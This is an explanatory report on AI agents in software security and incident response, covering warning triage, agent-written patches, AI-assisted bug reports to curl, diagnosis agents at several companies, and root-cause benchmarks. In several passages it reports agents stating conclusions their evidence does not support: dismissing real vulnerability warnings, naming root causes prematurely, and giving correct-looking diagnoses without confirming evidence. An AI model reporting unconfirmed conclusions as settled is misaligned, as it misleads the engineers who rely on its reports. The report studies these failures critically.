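Flaws involving cookies, trust boundaries, cryptography and hashing make up about a quarter of the real cases but about nine in ten of the wrong dismissals. For an injection flaw, the agent can follow the input to the place where it does damage. But a program with weak hashing runs as its author intended, so the agent has to know that the algorithm is no longer safe for the purpose. According to Xiong and Zhang, the agent may treat such a warning as only advice on good practice, or assume a protection that does not exist.

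In real projects, the agent setup that removed the most false warnings also discarded many real ones. The researchers sampled 50 CodeQL warnings from open-source Java projects, and one of them labelled most of the sample by hand. OpenHands with GPT-5 had the best rate in this test, recognising 93.3% of the false warnings. The published percentages imply that it dismissed 28 of 30 false warnings but also 12 of 18 real ones, with two warnings apparently left without a verdict. OpenHands with DeepSeek Chat kept all 19 real warnings but removed only 12 of the 31 false ones. A team that chose its filter by how many false warnings it removed would pick the GPT-5 version and lose two-thirds of the real warnings.

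SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4 did much better on 50 warnings from C and C++ projects, whose developers had fixed the flaws after the model's training ended. It removed 21 of the 22 false warnings but also one of the 28 real ones. When the researchers gave the same model the files the agent had opened in a single prompt, it recognised only 8 of the 22 false warnings, so searching step by step mattered more than the amount of code. However, at least 12 of the 22 were about supposedly unused variables, and success with those is a poor guide to how the agent would handle warnings about weak encryption.

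The agent wrongly dismisses most of what a fixed rule against outdated algorithms catches, which cancels much of the benefit of running static analysis alongside it. Xiong and Zhang advise against unconditional automatic dismissal. A team can still use an agent to sort warnings and have an engineer read a sample of the dismissed ones for each type of flaw, since an overall error rate would hide the differences in the table.

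### Applying the agent's fix

An agent's patch can pass every test and still be wrong, because a test suite checks only the behaviour somebody thought to test. Suppose an application serves files from one folder, and an agent reports that a request for "../passwords" gets a file from the folder above. The agent's patch deletes every "../" from the requested name, so the original attack fails. But a request for "....//passwords" now works, because deleting the "../" in the middle leaves another "../" behind.

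Other patches stop the attack but do damage elsewhere, as iLert's network policy did. A patch can also remove a check that the program needs. Suppose a permission check crashes when a request has no user attached, and an agent reports that attackers could use the crash to take the service down. If the patch skips the check for such requests, the crash stops, but anyone who is not logged in gets access.

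Khurana and Jain grade the verification of a fix on a five-level scale. The lowest level requires only confirming that the application still runs. The next three require, in order, repeating the original attack, running a full set of functional tests, and searching for newly introduced vulnerabilities. The highest covers the whole class of flaw, including variants of the attack. The patch that deletes "../" would pass the first two levels and probably the third, because functional tests rarely include hostile file names.

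The largest source of evidence on agents' security work shows whether maintainers accepted it, not whether it was correct. In *Security in the Age of AI Teammates*, Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests that five coding agents had opened in popular GitHub repositories, and classified 1,293 of them, about 4%, as security-related. Relatively few of these were narrow vulnerability fixes. More often, the agents added tests, documentation, safer configuration or better error handling.

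Maintainers merged 86.6% of the security pull requests from OpenAI's Codex but only 49.6% of those from GitHub's Copilot. Across all five agents, they merged security pull requests less often than non-security ones and took longer to review them. The median review time was 3.92 hours for security pull requests and 0.11 hours (under seven minutes) for the rest. Siddiq and colleagues interpret this as closer scrutiny, though some of the extra time may be spent waiting for a qualified reviewer.

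The researchers looked for features that rejected pull requests had in common, but did not ask the maintainers why they rejected them. Complexity and wordiness, such as a long title, predicted rejection better than security terms did. A complicated patch may be more likely to contain a mistake, or a tired reviewer may be less willing to read it, and the data cannot separate these explanations. Merge rates also do not show how many accepted patches would fail against a slightly altered attack.

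Evidence from curl is much smaller but directly concerns patch quality. In November 2026, Anthropic's OSS Scanner, a service that checks important open-source projects, sent the project 45 suspected vulnerabilities, several with a proposed patch. Stenberg reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that some patches were almost exactly right, but that the developers more often had to study the report and write the fix themselves. One finding recommended replacing curl's correct behaviour with the behaviour it warned against, so a team that applied the suggestion without reading it would have created the vulnerability.

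### Sending unverified findings to others

When someone sends an agent's finding to another project without checking it, that project's maintainers have to check it. When curl still paid rewards for vulnerability reports, Stenberg wrote that each report occupied three or four of the seven people on its security team for 30 minutes to three hours each. A false report could therefore waste 1.5 to 12 hours of skilled work, while taking the sender almost no effort.

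Early in 2026, this happened several times a week. *Daniel's week January 16, 2026* (Stenberg, 2026) describes seven reports that arrived within sixteen hours. Some identified real bugs, but none identified a vulnerability. According to LWN, a news site about free software, Stenberg had tried several countermeasures. He required people to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports they stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, but they could return the next day under a new account. Shaming them in public helped a little. Finally, *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (Stenberg, 2026) announced that the project would remove the financial incentive by ending its rewards on January 31.

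By then the project had also received very useful reports from people working with AI. In autumn 2025, researchers using tools from the security companies ZeroPath and Aisle sent curl 809 possible problems. *Daniel's week October 17, 2025* (Stenberg, 2025) reports that about 15% led to confirmed problems and fixes. That is low precision, but Stenberg welcomed the work and kept cooperating with both researchers. Aisle's engineers went on to contribute dozens of code changes. By autumn 2026, they had found 35 of curl's published vulnerabilities, more than any other group or person.

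Around March 2026, reports in general improved, and *curl up 2026 summary* (Stenberg, 2026) calls the new situation "high quality chaos". Willison (2026) quotes Stenberg as saying that by late May, curl was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate. The maintainers were so overloaded that they accepted no vulnerability reports in July.

If curl's maintainers had ignored AI-assisted reports, they would have missed the September report of a serious memory error. A researcher at Anthropic found the flaw with OSS Scanner and sent a complete reproduction that anyone could run. curl's security team confirmed it within hours and brought the next release forward by two weeks. The flaw could let a malicious server run code on a user's machine, although only under conditions very hard to meet. It was only the third curl vulnerability since 2021 that the project rated HIGH,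 the second-highest of its four levels.

The same service then sent the 45 findings in November. curl's developers reached these verdicts:

| Verdict | Findings |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, all of low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The scanner's precision was 11% by the stricter count, but 41 of the 45 findings (91%) pointed to a real problem in the code. Stenberg concludes that the reports were of high quality but far too often classified bugs as vulnerabilities. The project had also recently raised its threshold for a low-severity vulnerability, so some of the 36 might have counted as vulnerabilities a year earlier. Some of the difference therefore comes from the project's definition of a vulnerability, which a sender can read before submitting a report.

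Stenberg says invented reports have practically disappeared, and the project had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026 by November. The burden now comes from the number of accurate reports about minor problems, many of which involve combinations of options that no real application is likely to use. These reports can run to hundreds of lines, and Stenberg wants the human sender to explain the problem briefly first. Since October 26, the project has required people to submit everything below HIGH severity in public, so that more volunteers can help assess it. He accepts that this gives attackers slightly more time to exploit the lesser flaws.

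### What a reviewer needs before acting

A reviewer first needs a reachable path, which is a way for an attacker's input to get to the faulty code in the program as people use it. Each step should be tied to a line of code or a setting that the reviewer can look up. For the serious curl flaw, the path began with a user uploading about 135 kilobytes to a malicious server, which then had to interrupt the transfer in a particular way. The team rated the flaw HIGH instead of CRITICAL because of these conditions.

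A decision to dismiss a warning needs similar evidence. In one of Xiong and Zhang's programs, the code appeared to fall back on a weak form of encryption. SWE-agent opened the configuration file, found that it selected a stronger form, and dismissed the warning. A reviewer can confirm that in a minute, but should check the production settings, which may differ from those stored with the code.

The next requirement is a reproduction, or a test that fails because of the flaw. It should run on the unmodified code and fail for the stated reason, since a badly written test can also crash. Stenberg says AI tools now often supply good reproductions, which used to be a difficult part of a reporter's work. But a reproduction alone is not enough, because many of curl's minor reports included one but described something that would never happen to a user.

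Weak hashing and similar flaws do not produce a crash or a stolen file, so there is no attack to replay. A test can instead check which algorithm the program uses against a written rule, such as the company's list of algorithms permitted for passwords. If no such rule exists, someone has to decide on one before the finding can be proven or disproven.

Finally, the reviewer needs a test that fails on the old code and passes on the new code. Tests of legitimate use should pass on both. In the file-serving example, a better patch would work out the requested file's final location and refuse anything outside the permitted folder.

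| Request | Original code | Patch that deletes "../" | Patch that checks the final location |
|---|---|---|---|
| report.pdf | Serves the file | Serves the file | Serves the file |
| ../passwords | Leaks the file | Finds nothing | Refuses |
| ....//passwords | Finds nothing | Leaks the file | Refuses |

A reviewer who tried only the first two requests would accept either patch. The third request shows that the weaker patch opened a new route.

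The expected result of each test should come from a source other than the agent that wrote the patch, such as the documentation, a technical standard or a developer who knows the intended behaviour. For the finding that curl's developers judged completely wrong, an agent could have written a test that failed on the correct code and passed on the vulnerable version.

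## Where do diagnosis agents help the engineer on call?

Diagnosis agents help most in the first minutes of an incident, when the on-call engineer has an alert but little evidence about its cause. Collecting that evidence means searching several systems, often in the middle of the night. Alex Palcuie, a reliability engineer for Anthropic's Claude models, calls language models superhuman at this step in *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, a 2026 talk at the QCon London software conference. He trusts Claude much less to explain the evidence, partly because it has repeatedly mistaken the effects of a lost cache for a shortage of servers. He says Claude does not fix Anthropic's incidents by itself.

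### Searches that an agent does faster

An agent can send many queries at once, while an engineer usually opens dashboards one at a time. Palcuie gives Claude the query behind the alert and a description of the system. Claude then splits the figures by region, cloud provider and error code, and compares them with last week's traffic. As at Google, the investigation can start when the alert fires, so the results are ready when the engineer reaches a computer.

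Agents also read logs quickly. In one incident, programs on Anthropic's servers were crashing and Palcuie was reading the logs by hand. A colleague with two or three months on the team and no on-call training had Claude Code read them too. Claude Code found the file, the line and the error message before Palcuie had finished two pages. It then counted the crashes over time and found that they affected two independent hardware platforms. Palcuie describes this as gathering signals, since Claude was not yet reasoning about the cause, which often lies somewhere other than the line where a program stops.

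Following one request through a large service by hand is slow because each program may keep its logs in a different place and format. A trace ID, an identifier that travels with the request, links the logs. Palcuie now asks Claude to collect the entries and build a timeline. The timeline might show that a request passed through three servers and exceeded a ten-second limit on the way, so the error appeared at the entrance to the service even though the delay happened further inside.

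An agent can do the same for thousands of requests. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes an example from the Amazon team that runs Kiro, a coding assistant. An alarm suggested that one AI model was short of capacity everywhere. The agent matched each failed response with the record of where it had been processed and found that 96.5% of the errors came from two isolated groups of servers. This led the team to discover uneven quotas and a hidden bug in another system that Kiro depends on. Somarouthu says an engineer could have done the same work, but not on a weekend night, in the middle of an incident, across dozens of accounts.

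Engineers on call also routinely ask what changed just before the fault. Anthropic keeps a curated record of major changes, such as new releases and altered settings. Given the time of an incident, Claude lists the changes around it and reads the code for a plausible connection. In a company that changes its software constantly, almost every incident follows some change, so the changes on the list are only possible causes. Palcuie sometimes has to stop Claude from announcing a root cause when it has found three possibilities. If a rollback is easy, he tries it and checks whether the errors fall.

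The simplest benefit Palcuie describes comes at the end of a shift. Claude condenses the 200 to 400 messages of a working day into a paragraph with links, and the next engineer starts from there. This only works if the people on call write down what they do as they go, but it doesn't depend on Claude diagnosing anything correctly.

### From server errors to suspected fraud

On 31 December 2025, internal server errors began to rise on Claude Opus 4.5, and Palcuie asked Claude Code to investigate. He had already written a file describing how a request travels through Anthropic's systems. A second file, shared across the company, lists the important tables in the company's data warehouse and describes how to query them.

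Claude retrieved the last hour of errors and found a failure in the image-processing code. That code had been in production for weeks without causing this error, so a new release was not the obvious explanation. Claude then opened three of the failing requests. The first contained exactly 22 images and a PDF, and further requests showed that the bug appeared when there were 22 images.

An engineer could reasonably have stopped there and reported the bug, but Claude also looked up who was sending the requests. About 200 accounts were sending exactly 22 images each, and all had started that night at roughly the same time. With another query, Claude found that about 4,000 accounts had been created in the same period, with the same email provider and the same pattern of address. The other 3,800 had been unused since 28 December. The accounts had signed up at nine a minute, so creating all 4,000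 would have taken more than seven hours. Claude told Palcuie to stop looking at the server errors, because this was fraud.

Palcuie says he would have looked only at the errors and passed them to the team responsible for the API, the interface other programs use to access Claude. He would not have called the account-abuse team on New Year's Eve. Both descriptions of the incident were partly right, since the code did mishandle these requests and somebody appeared to control thousands of accounts. But fixing the bug would have stopped the alert and left the 3,800 unused accounts in place.

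The evidence of coordination is strong, because 200 unrelated customers are very unlikely to all start sending 22 images on the same night. The evidence about the accounts' purpose is weaker, and Palcuie doesn't report what the account-abuse team concluded. He also picked this case because it astonished him, so it doesn't show how often such investigations succeed. The case suited an agent well because each step was a factual question that a query could answer in seconds, and each answer led to the next question. Claude also had access to the error logs, the source code and the sign-up data, which belong to separate teams in many companies.

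### Speed figures from two teams

Somarouthu's main example began at 2:33 on a Sunday morning, when an alarm went off for model responses that were stalling halfway. The agent posted its diagnosis 13 minutes and 35 seconds later. Somarouthu says the agent had ruled out every competing hypothesis, but its diagnosis left two possible causes open, a production bug and a problem with scaling capacity. The engineer had to decide whether to escalate the incident or have the bug addressed.

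Somarouthu also reports that 96.9% of the agent's tool calls only read data. This limits the damage the agent can do while investigating, but doesn't make its diagnoses any more likely to be right. The remaining 3.1% may also carry most of the risk, because one bad change can do more harm than many searches. Ghosh, Liu and colleagues (2026) warn that agents' queries can also overload monitoring systems designed for people to query. Their paper, *Diviner*, describes the diagnosis agent that Meta built for its own infrastructure.

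Anthropic's *Claude on call* describes a team that looks after continuous integration, the automatic building and testing of code changes. Claude posts its first analysis a median of 14 minutes after an incident opens, and in the fastest cases it names the root cause within four minutes. One evening, a colleague told the on-call engineer that about 44 tests on a new service were not running. Claude traced the problem to a feature flag (a switch that turns part of a program on or off without a new release) that someone had turned on that morning. The colleague turned the flag off, and three minutes later Claude reported that the error rate was back to normal.

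Neither team reports how often its agent's diagnosis is right. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude does not always get it right the first time. Somarouthu mentions hundreds of corrections against thousands of completed runs, but that ratio isn't an error rate, because one stored correction may cover a mistake that occurred in many runs, and a wrong diagnosis that nobody noticed leads to no correction.

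The two times are also hard to compare. Kiro's comes from one incident and is measured from the alarm, while Anthropic's is a median measured from when an incident opens, which may be some time after the first alert. Neither team gives a comparable figure for engineers working without the agent, and both are writing about their own company's product.

### One incident at Grafana

*A tale of two incident responses* (2026), from Grafana Labs, which sells monitoring software, compares the company's agent with the on-call team during the same outage. The agent, investigating in the background, found the cause in eight minutes, and the team found it in 28.

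The cause of the incident was a database query that an AI tool had written to analyse how customers used a product. The query had passed its tests and a human review, but under real traffic it used up the database's connections. The engineers spent most of their time working out whether their own release was to blame. The agent tested several hypotheses in parallel, comparing query volume and delays with recent code changes.

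The engineers and the agent reached the same conclusion, so the diagnosis was probably correct. But Grafana, which sells the agent, chose to publish this single incident while promoting the agent to its customers. It does not report how often its engineers were faster or how often the agent was wrong. The agent gave its answer a confidence of 0.91, but one correct answer isn't enough to tell whether answers with that confidence are right 91% of the time.

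Grafana also doesn't report when the service recovered. The engineers were reverting releases and restarting clusters during the investigation. One of those steps may have ended the outage before the team knew the cause, in which case the 20-minute lead made no difference to users.

### Why a faster hypothesis may not shorten an outage

Time to a first hypothesis ends when the agent names a possible cause. Time to restored service ends when users can work normally again. If the stages of an incident follow one another, then:

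time to restored service = detection + diagnosis + decision + repair

Faster diagnosis shortens only one of these terms, so the benefit depends on how large that term was. Snowflake's *Troubleshoot Incidents Faster by Giving Your AI SRE Unified Telemetry* (2026), a vendor's article, gives unverified figures from its customers for a complex incident: 10 minutes to detect, 120 to investigate and 15 to repair. The table compares these with an invented incident in which the repair takes longest. It leaves out the time for decisions in both cases.

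| Incident | Detection | Diagnosis | Repair | Total | Total if diagnosis takes 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow to diagnose | 10 min | 120 min | 15 min | 145 min | 35 min |
| Slow to repair | 10 min | 15 min | 120 min | 145 min | 140 min |

The same agent shortens the first outage by 76% and the second by 3%. Mitigation times for real incidents vary about as widely. Ghosh and colleagues found that median times in Meta's records differed by more than a factor of ten. Engineers ended some incidents by reverting a change or moving traffic elsewhere, but had to repair data or retrain a model to end others.

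The stages also overlap. Many engineers try to restore service before they know the cause, as Llamas recommends. If a rollback ends an outage after five minutes, a diagnosis that arrives after eight is too late to shorten the outage, though it can help prevent a repeat.

A wrong hypothesis can prolong an outage. Suppose an engineer working alone would find the cause in 40 minutes. After 10 minutes, an agent posts a hypothesis, and the engineer stops to check it. If it is right, the check takes 5 minutes and the diagnosis is complete after 15. If it is wrong, the diagnosis takes 40 minutes plus the time spent on the check.

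Suppose also that the agent is right 45% of the time, the rate at which Meta's agent identified the exact cause in scored cases. If a false lead takes 5 minutes to reject, the average time to a correct diagnosis falls from 40 minutes to 31.5. If a false lead takes 30 minutes to reject, the average rises to about 45. The first hypothesis arrives after 10 minutes in both cases, so a team that tracked only the time to first hypothesis would not see that the agent was slowing it down in the second case.

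### Measurements of recovery time

*From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) grades the evidence for 22 systems that use language models to run services. It counts deployment in production as evidence that people use a system, but not that outcomes improved. To show improvement, it requires a controlled comparison in production that measures both recovery and harmful side effects. Only two of the systems could change a live service, and neither had such evidence.

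No published controlled study appears to compare recovery times with and without a diagnosis agent. The available studies follow agents in ordinary use, so it is hard to separate the agents' effect from everything else that changed.

D'Antonio and Xie (2025) describe their AWS team's use of a diagnosis agent in *Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation*. The team, which runs an online data reporting service, used an agent based on Claude Sonnet 3.7 for 17 weeks and 232 incident tickets. The agent posted its first comment after a median of 36 seconds, but the tickets stayed open for days.

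D'Antonio and Xie report a downward trend in resolution time, but their weekly figures don't show one over the whole study. Alarm tickets took an average of about 4.2 days to resolve in the first eight weeks and 4.7 in the last nine. Customer tickets rose from about 7.8 days to 9.6. These increases don't show that the agent slowed the team down, because the number of tickets doubled in the second period and a ticket can stay open long after users have their service back. The agent was active throughout, so the study has no comparison group. The researchers wished they had recorded the time to diagnosis.

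The agent helped little with new kinds of failure. In one incident, the fault was in an internal software library that no document covered. The agent retrieved a loosely related runbook, and the on-call engineer solved the problem by intuition.

Sellers' claims about recovery are harder still to assess. Shan and Ratchford write that Datadog's agent reduces time to resolution "by up to 95%", but they don't explain how the company measured this, and a maximum doesn't show the typical result. Faster recovery at a company that uses AI may also have other causes. According to TechTarget's *Datadog shops*, mean time to repair at the game publisher Krafton, a Datadog customer, fell from 53.5 minutes to 10.3. Krafton uses AI to help with debugging, but its engineer Junghun Kim attributes the drop to years of work on how the company responds to incidents, "not some sort of AI magic".

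The most informative figures come from Meta, although the agent's own builders collected them. Ghosh and colleagues report that the agent produced a first useful hypothesis a median of 7 minutes after starting and a final conclusion after about 15. They also measured the time from detection to mitigation, which is much closer to what users experience. In groups whose experts had written diagnostic procedures for the agent, that time was about 52% lower for incidents in which the agent took part, compared with only 0 to 10% lower in groups without such procedures. The engineers' estimated effort before mitigation fell by about 15%.

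Much of the benefit seems to depend on what a team teaches its agent, given the gap between 52% and 0 to 10%. But teams that write good procedures may also have better monitoring and more predictable failures, and writing the procedures may help their engineers directly. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that differences in staffing and incident mix could explain part of the result.

In one controlled test, Claude investigated past incidents with and without Meta's harness. The harness reduced the average running time by 52%, coincidentally the same figure as for mitigation, and raised the score for naming the exact cause by 11 percentage points. The incidents were already over, so the test could not measure recovery time.

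Ghosh and colleagues also observe that an experienced engineer can beat the agent on a familiar failure, and that a correct diagnosis is of little use during an incident if it comes after mitigation. Meta therefore starts some investigations from more sensitive alerts, before the symptoms are bad enough to open an incident. In matched cases, this made the agent's results available a median of about half an hour earlier. These alerts are noisier, so Meta has to limit how much work each one can trigger. The researchers have not yet shown that the earlier results restored service sooner.

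## How often do diagnosis agents name the true cause?

Diagnosis agents now find the faulty component in most benchmark cases, but they explain the fault correctly much less often. In an October 2026 comparison, the best agents named the right component in 87 to 89% of cases. On an older benchmark, where agents may also have to say what went wrong and when, the best published agents fully answer about 44% of cases. In a third test, GPT-5 made almost half of its correct diagnoses without collecting the evidence to confirm them. These tests used different models and failures, so differences in what the agents had to identify explain only part of the gap between the figures.

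### How a diagnosis benchmark works

To score a diagnosis, researchers need failures whose cause they already know. They can collect these from past operations or inject faults into a working system. *Cloud-OpsBench* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) injected faults into two demonstration applications, an online shop with 11 services (OnlineBoutique) and a train-ticket system with 41 (TrainTicket). Both ran on Kubernetes, widely used software for running programs across many machines. In Kubernetes, each machine is called a node and each running copy of a service is called a pod.

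The researchers compiled 57 types of fault, including a wrong database port, an overloaded pod and a function that pauses for no reason. For each case, an automated process restored the application to a healthy state, injected one fault and checked that the expected symptom appeared. This check is needed because Kubernetes can work around some faults, for instance by starting a pod on another machine. Of 800 planned cases, 46 produced no stable or diagnosable symptom, which left 754.

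Next, the process recorded the failing system's responses to 12 diagnostic tools, including ones that list pods, read logs, test connections and show source code. These recordings let each agent choose its own queries while investigating the same failure. The agent starts with a description of the symptom and lists of possible components and fault types, but has no access to the record of the injection. It has to return one component and one fault type.

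Benchmarks score up to three parts of an answer: which component failed, why, and when the fault began. Cloud-OpsBench's main score, joint accuracy, counts a case as correct only if both the component and the fault type are right. Requiring every part to be right lowers scores considerably. An agent that got each of three parts right 80% of the time, independently, would get all three right in only 51% of cases (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8).

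### OpenRCA's scores since 2025

OpenRCA, which Junjielong Xu and colleagues published in 2025, was the first widely used test of this kind for language models. It contains 335 failures from a telecom system, a bank and an online market. The failures fall into 28 categories of cause, according to *From General Agents to RCA Experts* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026). Each case covers half an hour of telemetry, and the agent must name one or more of the component, the reason and the start time (to within 60 seconds). In the market system, the agent has to choose among 56 components and 15 reasons, so a random guess at both has a 1 in 840 chance of being right.

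In *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?*, Gopal and Krishnan (2026) extracted the telemetry for one half-hour and got about 2 GB, far more than a model can read at once. OpenRCA's own agent, RCA-Agent, handles this volume by writing and running Python code that searches the files. At first it solved only 11.3% of the cases, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model at the time. Later agents have roughly quadrupled that score. They include RCAFlow, by Gao and colleagues, which turns troubleshooting documents into a workflow, and the agent in *EviRCA*, by Wang, Qin and colleagues (2026).

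| Agent | Model | Cases answered completely |
|---|---|---|
| RCA-Agent, first result | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.3% |
| RCA-Agent, rerun by Gopal and Krishnan | GPT-5.2 | 22% |
| RCAFlow | DeepSeek-V3 | 39%, or 41% with extra procedures |
| EviRCA | Two models from different families | 40.6% to 43.9% |

The figures for the rerun and for RCAFlow are averages across the three systems, weighted by number of cases. RCA-Agent's score about doubled with a newer model, but knowledge of the systems made a larger difference. RCAFlow uses a knowledge base built from a file of fault-handling rules that comes with OpenRCA. Without that knowledge base, its score falls from 39% to 12%.

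Gopal and Krishnan tested the value of such knowledge more carefully, using two separate deployments of the market system with the same services and types of fault. They gave a model an agent's failures on the first deployment, along with the correct answers, and had it write rules for telling the faults apart. On the second deployment, these rules raised the number of solved cases from 11 to 28 out of 78. Rules that the model wrote from only the names of the faults and metrics raised it to 15. After correction for multiple testing, the gain from 11 to 28 is still statistically significant, but the difference between 15 and 28 is not.

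They also found that a sensible-looking instruction can make diagnosis less accurate. Their agent followed a fixed procedure that included a rule to favour the component with the earliest anomaly, on the assumption that later anomalies are knock-on effects. When they deleted that rule, the agent solved 19 of the 78 cases instead of 11, and its median error in the start time fell from 700 seconds to 34. This result comes from a single run, and they report no significance test.

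The benchmark's data probably explains this. Gopal and Krishnan examined all 70 cases from the first market deployment. The median time between one injected fault and the next was 26.6 minutes, less than the half-hour of data an agent receives, and the shortest was about three minutes. In 26 cases, the half-hour contained a second labelled fault. An agent that picks the earliest anomaly may therefore pick a remnant of the previous fault. Picking the earliest anomaly might still work well for an engineer facing an isolated outage, so advice tuned on OpenRCA may not carry over to production.

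The audit also found smaller problems. Metrics were sampled once a minute and no fault began exactly when a sample was taken, so the data never show an exact start time, though the 60-second tolerance allows for this. One answer gives the component as "frontend", but the telemetry contains only numbered copies such as "frontend-0". An agent can lose a point for a mismatch like this even if it has understood the failure. Gopal and Krishnan did not check whether the labelled causes are right.

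### Naming only the faulty component

The highest scores in 2026 come from an easier question and cleaner data. Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Free to Look, Free to Reason*, combined eight public datasets, including OpenRCA and its successor, OpenRCA 2.0, which has 500 cases from three demonstration applications. They screened 542 cases and rejected 194, more than a third. In 69 of the rejected cases, the period before the fault was already abnormal or another fault was close by. In another 56, the telemetry showed no evidence of the fault, so no agent could be expected to find the cause by investigation. They selected 90 of the remaining cases to form a new dataset, RCAtlas.

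An agent's first answer counts as correct if it names the faulty service, pod or node, even if it gets the reason or time wrong. Bi and colleagues gave each model one of three simple harnesses. The first sends a selection of the evidence in a single prompt. The second lets the model query the telemetry with SQL. The third is OpenAI's Codex, which can write any kind of analysis.

| Model | Codex | SQL agent | Single prompt |
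|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 68.9% | 68.5% | 60.4% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | not run | 71.1% | 60.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 85.6% | 78.9% | 75.6% |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 74.4% | 64.4% | 57.8% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 87.0% | 84.1% | 74.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 86.7% | not run | 82.2% |

A random ranking identifies the right component in 5.5% of cases, and the best method without a language model does so in 38.9%. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 88.9% in Codex with more reasoning time, the highest in the study, at about 26 cents and 277 seconds per case. It scored 85.6% in one run through the SQL agent, taking 45 seconds per case. The study had only 90 cases, so the small differences between the top models don't establish which is best.

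Bi and colleagues also tested five agents that researchers had designed specifically for diagnosis. On cheaper models, these agents' average scores ranged from 16% to 53%, compared with 65% to 77% for the simple harnesses. The specialised agents follow procedures that partly determine what the model reads and when. The test may have been unfair to some of them. Three had no published code, so Bi and colleagues rebuilt them from their descriptions. One normally selects its procedure from a fault type in the alert, which Bi and colleagues withheld because it would have given away the answer.

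A weaker model's answers also vary between runs, which average scores don't show. Three runs of Codex with GPT-6 Luna scored 62%, 69% and 76% on the same 90 cases. Across the harnesses, Luna was inconsistent on about a third of the cases, solving them in some runs but not in others, compared with 7 to 8% for GPT-6.1 Sol. An engineer who sees one diagnosis from Luna can't tell whether another run would have named a different component.

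### Naming the fault as well

Cloud-OpsBench requires agents to name both the faulty component and the type of fault. Wang and colleagues tested eleven models using the same simple agent and a limit of 20 steps. Average joint accuracy was 0.59 on the online shop and 0.49 on the train-ticket system, and the best scores were 0.78 and 0.68. The table shows six of the models, along with their rates of evidence closure.

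| Model | Shop: right answer | Shop: evidence closure | Train tickets: right answer | Train tickets: evidence closure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.35 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| GPT-5 | 0.68 | 0.39 | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.40 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.42 | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.39 |

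On the shop system, every model was better at naming the faulty component than the type of fault. GPT-5 named the right component in 86% of cases but the right fault type in 69%, because different faults in one component can cause similar symptoms. On the train-ticket system, some models were better at naming the fault type than the component. Many of its services share a database, so an agent could recognise a database failure but blame the service that reported it.

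Accuracy depended heavily on the type of fault. On the train-ticket system, GPT-5 solved 88% of the easy cases and 89% of the medium ones, but none of the hard ones, which were performance faults such as network delays. In these faults, every pod looks healthy and the slowness spreads through many services. The best model, Qwen3.5-Plus, solved 29% of them. A team whose outages are mostly slowdowns would learn little from an agent's average score.

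### Right answers without the evidence

For each case, Wang and colleagues listed the facts that an investigation must establish to confirm the cause. Two practitioners reviewed the lists, and the team revised 9.4% of them. An agent reaches evidence closure when its queries have returned all the necessary facts, by any permitted route.

One case shows how this works. The shop's shipping service had no pods to send requests to. Kubernetes matches a service to its pods by a label, and here the service was looking for "shipping_service" while the pods carried the label "shippingservice". To confirm this mismatch, an agent has to establish that the service has no pods (M1). It then has to read the label the service looks for (M2) and the label on the pods (M3), or find both in a configuration file (M4). In logical notation, where ∧ means "and" and ∨ means "or":

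evidence closure = M1 ∧ [M4 ∨ (M2 ∧ M3)]

The agent established M1 and M2, then correctly reported a label mismatch without looking at the pods' label. The benchmark also gives partial credit, averaging the parts joined by "and" and taking the better of the parts joined by "or". The agent therefore scored (1 + ½) / 2 = 0.75 for its evidence but did not reach closure.

GPT-5 gave the right diagnosis in 68% of cases on both the shop and the train-ticket system. But 49% of its correct diagnoses on the shop and 43% on the train-ticket system lacked evidence closure, meaning the evidence to confirm them. These unconfirmed diagnoses made up 33.1% of all cases on the shop and 29.4% on the train-ticket system.

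The researchers read 100 such investigations by three models, including GPT-5, to check whether the agents had used good evidence that the researchers forgot to list. In 73%, the agent had stopped at a revealing log message or event without tracing it to the underlying setting or resource. In another 22%, the evidence fitted more than one fault and the agent had guessed. In only 5% had the agent confirmed the cause in a valid way that wasn't on the list.

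A lucky answer earns full marks on a benchmark, but the engineer on call doesn't know the correct answer and can judge only the evidence. Wang and colleagues' figures let us calculate how often a diagnosis was right with and without closure.

| Model and application | Right when the evidence was complete | Right when it was incomplete |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, shop | 90% | 54% |
| GPT-5, train tickets | 96% | 49% |
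| Qwen3-14B, shop | 60% | 20% |
| Qwen3-14B, train tickets | 54% | 6% |

GPT-5's diagnoses were nearly always right when the evidence was complete, and right about half the time when it had gaps. If both kinds reach the engineer stated with equal confidence, the 68% average is too low for the first and too high for the second. Some of the difference in accuracy arises because faults that are easy to solve are also easy to document. Complete evidence also isn't enough, since the smaller Qwen model often collected every necessary fact and still drew the wrong conclusion.

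Missing evidence can matter even when the diagnosis is right. In another case, a service in the train-ticket system was trying to reach its database on port 34001. The agent confirmed that the connection failed and correctly reported an invalid port, but never looked up the port the database was using, 3306. Someone would have had to find it before fixing the fault. In a third case, the agent blamed slow responses in the shop on a delay in the program's code. The code did contain a three-second pause, but the agent had never opened it. An overloaded pod or a slow network can also delay responses, and each needs a different repair. If engineers acted on the same guess the next time responses were slow, they could end up changing healthy code while the slowdown continued.

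Other benchmark designers have also started to score evidence. In *A Multi-Dataset Benchmark for Evaluating LLM Agents in Microservice Failure Diagnosis*, Cai, Nie and colleagues (2026) argue that checking only the final cause cannot distinguish reasoning based on evidence from "keyword luck". In their 400 cases, agents also earn points for the key evidence they cover in the logs, metrics and traces.

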